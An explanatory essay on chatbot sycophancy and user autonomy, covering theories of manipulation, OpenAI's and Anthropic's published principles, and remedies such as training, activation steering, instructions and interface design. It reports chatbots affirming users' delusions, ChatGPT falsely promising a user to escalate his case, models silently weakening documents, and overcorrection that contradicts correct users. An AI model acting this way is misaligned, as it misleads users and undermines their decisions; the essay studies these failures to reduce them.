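Outsiders can judge the conversation more reliably than they can judge the person. A reader of Daniel's transcript can check whether the chatbot invented a motive for Anna, left out her side of the story, or turned "sometimes" into "always". The reader doesn't need to know what Daniel really values to do this. These checks can show that he decided on poor information, but not that he would have decided differently on good information.

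### Can a chatbot manipulate without meaning to?

Many accounts of manipulation imply that the chatbot didn't manipulate Daniel, even if it led him to a decision he wouldn't otherwise have made. *Online Manipulation* (2019), by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, defines manipulation as hidden influence that deliberately exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. Neither the chatbot nor anyone at the company had a plan for Daniel and Anna.

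Michael Klenk gives a broader account in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022). He argues that manipulators want to influence a person and do not care whether their method shows that person good reasons, and that they need not hide anything. A salesman who uses whatever pitch closes the sale fits this description even if everything he says is true.

Training on users' approval produces something similar, because it favours replies that users like, whether or not those replies help them see their situation clearly. But Klenk's account requires an aim. If the chatbot has anything like an aim, it is to write replies that Daniel will approve of, and his break with Anna is a side effect. The chatbot might therefore count as manipulating him into liking it but not into cutting off his sister.

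Critics can also object that carelessness isn't enough to make influence manipulative. A friend who says "she sounds awful" without thinking has influenced Daniel carelessly, yet few people would call that manipulation. Calling a chatbot careless is also odd if it cannot care about anything. One reply is to apply the word to the developer. A company is careless in the ordinary sense if it rewards its chatbot for winning approval, learns that this produces one-sided advice and continues anyway. Developers have had clear warning of this problem since the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

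Yang cites Klenk's argument that designers need a clear boundary between influence and manipulation, and research in which users mistook some manipulative chatbot behaviour for ordinary help. The boundary matters for deciding whom to blame, but it matters less for Daniel's autonomy, because his reasons were equally one-sided whether or not anyone intended them to be.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

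OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave. The October 2026 version lists five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Another is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. These two values conflict when a request seems likely to work against the user who makes it.

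*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's passage on this conflict. OpenAI rejects both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because the second is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. In OpenAI's example, a user might come to regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as the user's decision.

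In Daniel's case, the chatbot should mention that he might regret the message, then write it if he still wants it. It should not refuse because it expects him to change his mind, or quietly write something milder. The thirty earlier replies would also have breached the Spec, because they took Daniel's side without his asking. Newsroom America reports that users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one because of what it thinks they would like to hear.

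Anthropic's equivalent is its constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. The January 2026 version, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), says that Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives while also caring about their long-term wellbeing. It warns against flattery, but also against paternalism and moralising. It accepts the kinds of reliance on Claude that users would "endorse on reflection".

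The two companies would therefore probably want much the same reply to Daniel, for different reasons. OpenAI starts from his intentions and asks the model to help him examine them, while Anthropic starts from concern for him, which includes respecting his choices. A model trained to care about users' wellbeing may notice sooner that Daniel is about to hurt himself, but it may also be more likely to overrule him. AlShikh's results fit that worry, though they come from business tasks and can't show that the constitution caused them. The silent changes also went against Anthropic's principles, since under the constitution it is dishonest for Claude to deliberately water down an answer and present it as its best.

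OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*), and Anthropic writes that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution's ideals.

Even a model that followed these principles perfectly would have trouble late in Daniel's conversation. Both companies, like Frankfurt and Dworkin, rely on what people would think on reflection, but by the thirtieth reply the chatbot has influenced Daniel's reflection. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The angry email is a fairly easy case, because most people know what it is like to regret one. Daniel's case is harder because he is no longer visibly angry when he asks for his message. If the chatbot asked whether he was sure, he could calmly reply that he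 had spent the whole evening thinking it over.

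## How can a chatbot agree less without taking control from the user?

A chatbot can agree less without taking control if its replies depend less on what the user hopes to hear and the user still draws the conclusion. Developers can work toward this by changing the model's training, internal activity or instructions, or the design of the product. Many of these changes reduce measured sycophancy, but in most tests researchers have examined only the chatbot's replies, so little is known about how the changes affect users. Some also overcorrect, making the chatbot contradict people who are right.

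### Training on examples where the user's opinion is irrelevant

In 2023, Wei and colleagues tried one of the earliest remedies. They took claims with known answers from public datasets, such as that a film review was positive, and paired each with an invented user who randomly agreed or disagreed with it. The correct reply depended only on the claim, so a model could not do well by always siding with the user or always opposing them. They also removed claims that the model got wrong when no user's opinion was included, because those examples couldn't train it to rely on its own knowledge.

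After a short round of this training, Google's PaLM models repeated users' opinions roughly 5 to 10 per cent less often, with no general loss on standard benchmarks. But the method needs claims with known answers, and no dataset contains the answer to a question like why Tom cancelled dinner. The reward correction that Shapira and colleagues derived has the same limit. A developer could write examples in which the right reply is that there is too little evidence to say, but somebody would have to decide how much evidence is enough.

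### Steering the model's internal activity

Developers can also intervene inside a trained model. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which it passes to the next layer. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues, working with Anthropic, describe how to find a pattern in these numbers that goes with a trait such as sycophancy:

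1. Ask the model the same questions under two kinds of instruction, one telling it to be sycophantic and one telling it not to be.
2. Record the activations at one layer while it writes its answers.
3. Average the activations for the sycophantic answers, do the same for the others, and subtract the second average from the first.

The result is a direction, v. To steer the model, developers add a multiple of v to the activations h while it writes:

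h′ = h + αv

A negative α pushes the model away from sycophancy. Suppose a layer's activations had only two numbers, which averaged (3, 1) for sycophantic answers and (1, 2) for the others. Then v, the difference between these averages, would be (2, −1). With α = −0.5, adding αv to an activation of (3, 1) would give (2, 1.5), halfway to the average for the other answers.

The effect of steering depends on the layer where it is applied. Yang and colleagues tested steering in both directions and chose the layer where it most changed the odds of a sycophantic answer, which was layer 15 in SmolLM3, 13 in OLMo 3 and 12 in Tülu 3. They also had a model grade the steered replies for coherence, because steering too strongly can make replies incoherent.

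In the Anthropic study, strongly steering a model after training also reduced its general ability. Adding the sycophantic direction during fine-tuning and then removing it afterwards reduced it less. Because the added direction already pushes the model toward sycophancy, fine-tuning builds less of that tendency into the model itself.

*Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that steering reduced sycophancy in all 30 configurations tested. In one involving deference to an authority, the rate for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 76.5 to 24.3 per cent. The three best models all ended at about 25 per cent, so a good deal of sycophancy remained. Configurations that started out more sycophantic usually improved more, as expected when most finish at similar rates.

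Steering may also change more than developers intend. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) steered Gemma 2 models using internal features that represent whom the model is addressing. In the chat-trained versions, pushing these features one way consistently increased sycophancy, and pushing them the other way reduced it. If sycophancy is partly linked to how a model fits its replies to the reader, suppressing it could also make explanations less suited to the person who asked.

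### Instructions and reworded questions

Users can reduce a chatbot's sycophancy by changing how they phrase their messages. *Ask don't tell* (Dubois et al., 2026) compared replies to questions with replies to assertions, varying how certain the user sounded, whether the assertion was in the first person, and whether it affirmed or denied something. Assertions produced substantially more sycophancy than questions. Sycophancy also increased as users sounded more certain and when they wrote in the first person.

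A chatbot can agree less by turning the user's assertion into a question and then answering it. According to the summary from AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, having the model do this reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic.

If Ruth wrote "I'm sure Tom is avoiding me", the model would answer a question like "Is Tom avoiding Ruth?" This removes her certainty, but the question still offers only one explanation for Tom's behavior. "Why is Tom avoiding me?" would be worse, because it is already a question and assumes that he is. Ruth could instead ask why a friend might cancel dinner twice in a month. If she rewords the question herself, she also keeps control over which question the chatbot answers.

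Plain instructions can still help. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) tested eight variants of Google's Gemini with a short rule against agreeing with false premises, flattering the user or validating unfounded beliefs. The rule worked better than an elaborate reasoning procedure in every variant except Gemini 3.0 Flash, with average sycophancy scores of 1.16 for the rule and 1.42 for the procedure. The paper attributes the difference to the extra room a long procedure gives a model to rationalise agreement. The short rule also reduced the severity of validation aimed at the user's ego, the worst category, by 60.9 per cent.

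Georgia Tech researchers reported in October 2026 that instructing a chatbot not to merely agree cut its delusion-affirming replies by 73.8 per cent in a simulation. The number that remain depends on the starting rate. If a chatbot had affirmed delusions in 60 per cent of its replies, a relative cut of that size would leave about 16 per cent, or roughly two replies in a twelve-turn conversation. Because the users were simulated, the study could not test whether the instruction would weaken a real person's delusion.

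*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) tested eight chatbot models without such an instruction, most of them now superseded, in 16 simulated conversations each. The models tended to perpetuate the simulated user's delusion instead of challenging it, and they offered a safety intervention, such as a suggestion to seek help, in only about 37 per cent of the turns where one applied.

A chatbot's instructions could be more selective if they changed with the conversation. In *AI Psychosis* (2026), a chatbot is given a score for how delusional the user's latest post appears and is told to respond accordingly. GPT-5 simulates the users, based on examples of how particular people write. A score could spare ordinary users needless challenges, but someone whose true story sounds strange might get a guarded reply without knowing why. They could dispute the score only if the product showed it to them.

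Instructions can also lose their effect. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, tried several corrections during conversations with simulated users, mostly on Claude Haiku 5.5. Telling the models to be honest, telling them that their replies had made the user more confident, and asking them to assess their own behaviour each led to open disagreement. But the models drifted back to affirming the user's delusion within a few turns once the user resumed the original line of conversation.

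When Luthra presented the same claims outside the conversation, the models could criticise them correctly. Luthra suspects that a brief correction cannot outweigh the model's many earlier affirming messages, but did not test this. This explanation would fit the analysis by Mehta and colleagues, who argue that a chatbot's consistency with itself preserves errors as well as good answers.

If so, asking a fresh copy of the model for a second opinion may work better than giving another instruction in the same conversation. The copy should receive the claim and the evidence but not the earlier replies. Allan Brooks did something similar when he took his supposed discovery to Gemini. A product could offer this as a button, though in Ruth's case the copy would still have only what she had typed.

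### Changes that users can see

These studies of training, steering and instructions measured models' replies. Researchers have tested some other remedies on people, including warnings, disclosure of a chatbot's hidden goals and chatbots that challenge the user. There is less evidence on changes to the interface.

One proposal is to let people see and edit what a chatbot remembers. Penn State's account of the two-week study by Jain and colleagues suggests giving users more control over how models use personal context, and suggests that models could detect and flag their own excessive agreement. The study tested neither idea. With an editable memory, Ruth could delete "Tom avoids conflict and is pulling away" or change it to "Ruth once wondered whether Tom was avoiding her". But she would have to check the memory, and she might leave a note alone because she agreed with it. Deleting one note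 also doesn't remove every cue, since the models in that study sometimes inferred people's politics from ordinary conversations.

Another option is to make people think before they see or act on advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people who made decisions with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide for themselves first, wait for the AI's suggestion, or ask to see it. People followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than with ones that showed the AI's advice with an explanation. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that judges its products by user ratings might drop those designs.

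An interruption can also stop people from doing what they want. In Yang's investment experiment, many people sent no letter when the assistant challenged their decision or asked to comment on it. Delaying Daniel's message to his sister until morning might be worth that risk, but delaying a tenant who has a deadline might not be.

A chatbot could also offer several explanations before giving any advice. Before telling Ruth how to approach Tom, it might mention that he could be overworked, short of money, worried about somebody at home or unhappy with the friendship. In the closest test with people, a number puzzle by Batista and Griffiths, random examples helped far more than examples chosen to refute a guess. This suggests that a range of possibilities may help more than a single counterargument, but working out why a friend cancelled dinner is very different from finding a rule for number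 sequences.

A control that a chatbot claims to offer helps the user only if it exists. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed over a million words from Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT. When Brooks tried to report what had happened, ChatGPT falsely promised to escalate the conversation for review by OpenAI, which gave him the impression that he had taken back control. Adler also found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. A product could use such flags to prompt a break, a fresh check or a review by a person.

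### When a remedy overshoots

Suppose 100 users each state an opinion, and 70 of them are right. A chatbot that always disagrees would give 30 correct replies, 40 fewer than one that always agrees, but it would get a perfect score on a test that included only the 30 mistaken users. A useful test therefore has to include users who are right, as Wei and colleagues' training data did.

A test for sycophancy also has to include users who bring new evidence, as the simulated conversations of Pulipaka and colleagues did. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that suppressing sycophancy can damage a model's ability to revise its answers for good reasons. A chatbot with that fault would score well on a test that measured only whether it gives in to pressure.

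*The Silicon Mirror* (2026) criticises earlier remedies for applying the same pressure whether or not the user is pushing a false premise. It proposes adjusting the chatbot's behaviour as the conversation develops. That could reduce needless contradiction, but the difficulty is then detecting when the user is wrong, because a system that misjudged this would push back hardest on users who were right.

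A chatbot can also overcorrect by giving false balance. If Tom had written to Ruth that he no longer wanted to be friends, a list of innocent reasons for missing dinner would mislead her. Or it can resist a user by promoting its own preferences, such as reconciliation in every family quarrel. A chatbot can even fail to defer to the user without saying so, as in the changes to business documents that AlShikh found.

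Tamai and Dan (2026), in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom*, simulated some of these trade-offs with 20 artificial students. Stressed students could consult a chatbot that affirmed them, listened, offered solutions, redirected them to reality, incited them or blamed them. After 50 simulated days in each of ten classrooms, students with the affirming chatbot were less self-reliant and more dependent on AI than students with no chatbot. But students with the chatbot that redirected them to reality were more stressed and less happy, and more of them stopped attending school.

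The simulation involved no real children, and its rules guaranteed some of the results. Self-reliance rose whenever a simulated student confided in a friend or kept a worry private, so it could never fall when there was no chatbot. The simulation is more useful as an illustration of why one measure isn't enough than as evidence of how real students would respond.

### One message, three replies

Here are three possible replies to Ruth's original message about Tom's cancelled dinners:

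- **Agreeing:** "That sounds hurtful, and I can see why you feel he's avoiding you. When somebody keeps cancelling, they're often pulling away. I'd give him some space and see if he makes an effort."
- **Contradicting:** "Tom isn't avoiding you. People get busy, and two cancelled dinners are nothing to worry about. You're reading too much into this, so just invite him again."
- **Reflective:** "It's disappointing to be cancelled on twice. I can't tell from that why he did it. He might be avoiding you, or something else might be going on. Did he give a reason or suggest another day? If you want to find out, you could ask how he's been."

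The agreeing reply lets Ruth decide how much space to give Tom, but it treats her explanation of why he cancelled as fact. The contradicting reply rejects that explanation on the same evidence, two cancelled dinners, and also tells her what to do. It would score well on a test that measured only agreement, but it gives Ruth no more reason to believe it than the agreeing reply does. If Tom really is avoiding her, the contradicting reply has talked her out of a correct suspicion.

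In the reflective reply, the chatbot accepts Ruth's disappointment without accepting her explanation, and leaves her to find out more and decide. It still steers her by treating Tom's reasons and the offer of another date as the facts that matter, and by suggesting that she ask him. But she can see those suggestions and turn them down, and the reply would work almost unchanged if she had written that Tom was probably just busy.

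Separating feelings from facts matters more when a belief is delusional. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) counts a reply as "unsafe empathy" if it validates the user's emotions while confirming a delusion or enabling harm. In delusional conversations, 73 to 81 per cent of the validating replies from open-source models met this definition. The longer these models accepted a deluded user's premises, the less they tended to intervene for the user's safety (a correlation of −0.443). With users who were distressed but not deluded, the correlation was mildly positive (0.256). A chatbot may offer help because it believes someone who says they can't cope, so a rule to challenge every premise could make it less safe for distressed users.

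The reflective reply also has a drawback for people who aren't in danger. Ruth may have wanted a sentence of sympathy, and a question gives her more work. Some people who talked to Day felt pushed by this kind of questioning. If Ruth says she only wants to vent, the chatbot can drop the question without inventing a motive for Tom.

### What companies report

The documents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released with new models all report less sycophancy. According to OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5, the standard version scored 0.052 on a sycophancy test, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better). In early measurements from real use, sycophancy fell by 69 per cent for free users and 75 per cent for paying users. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, scored 70 to 85 per cent lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions.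 Google said that Gemini 3, released the same month, was less sycophantic than earlier versions.

Newer models have replaced all three, so these figures show progress in 2025 but don't describe today's chatbots. They also can't be used to rank the companies, because each used its own test. A 70 per cent reduction from a high starting point can leave more sycophancy than a 30 per cent reduction from a low one.

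Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London tested several chatbots by posing as a user with signs of psychosis. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reports that Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and the newer ChatGPT model held back. Those versions are also out of date, but the contrast suggests that a capable chatbot need not encourage delusions.

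Companies may fear that users will leave a less agreeable chatbot, and the evidence on this is mixed. In the comparison by Ibrahim's team, more people wanted to continue with the sycophantic chatbot than with either alternative. But Conlon and Schwardmann found that their participants did not prefer greater sycophancy, and that leading models were not becoming more sycophantic over time. The results may differ because people want different things from a chatbot when they are upset than when they have money to invest.

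### Why a lower score may not mean more control

Sycophancy tests score a chatbot's replies. Several of the tests listed in *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) measure how far a model's position moves with the user's, whether it favours the user's idea over someone else's, how readily it accepts delusional statements, and how often it picks a sycophantic answer over a neutral one. None of these tests requires a user to make a decision.

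A chatbot that urged everyone to become vegetarian would score very well on a test of not mirroring its users, yet it might change more minds than one that agreed with them. A chatbot can also take over a decision without flattering anyone, for example by writing every message that someone sends to a partner. Chandra and colleagues found that truthful replies and warnings did not prevent all delusional spirals in their model.

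Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot was measurably sycophantic, yet on average it moved people away from their initial leanings. That can be good for their judgement if they learned something, but people with opposite leanings would also move closer together if the chatbot nudged them all towards the same answer. People did better on questions with a correct answer, which suggests that some of the movement was learning. On questions about values, we can't tell from convergence alone whether people thought more carefully or adopted the chatbot's priorities.

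A direct test would randomly assign people to a chatbot with the remedy, the same chatbot without it, or no chatbot. Before the conversation, they would write down what they believed, what they cared about and what they were inclined to do. Researchers would then measure several things:

- **Accuracy:** whether people's beliefs moved towards the truth on matters where the researchers knew the answer, including cases where people had been right at the start.
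- **Fit with values:** whether people who cared about different things still reached different decisions, and whether those decisions matched what they had written.
- **Knowledge of sources:** whether people could say which ideas were their own, which came from the chatbot, and what evidence supported them.
- **Ability to redirect:** whether people could reject a suggestion, change their minds and get the chatbot to carry out the new decision faithfully.
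- **Later endorsement:** whether they stood by the decision some weeks later, after hearing from others affected by it.

People would also rate how much control they felt, but researchers should report this separately. Ruth would have given her first conversation a high rating and failed the question about sources, because she mistook the reply for a second opinion. With the reflective reply, she might feel less certain and even a little less in control, but understand much better what evidence she had.
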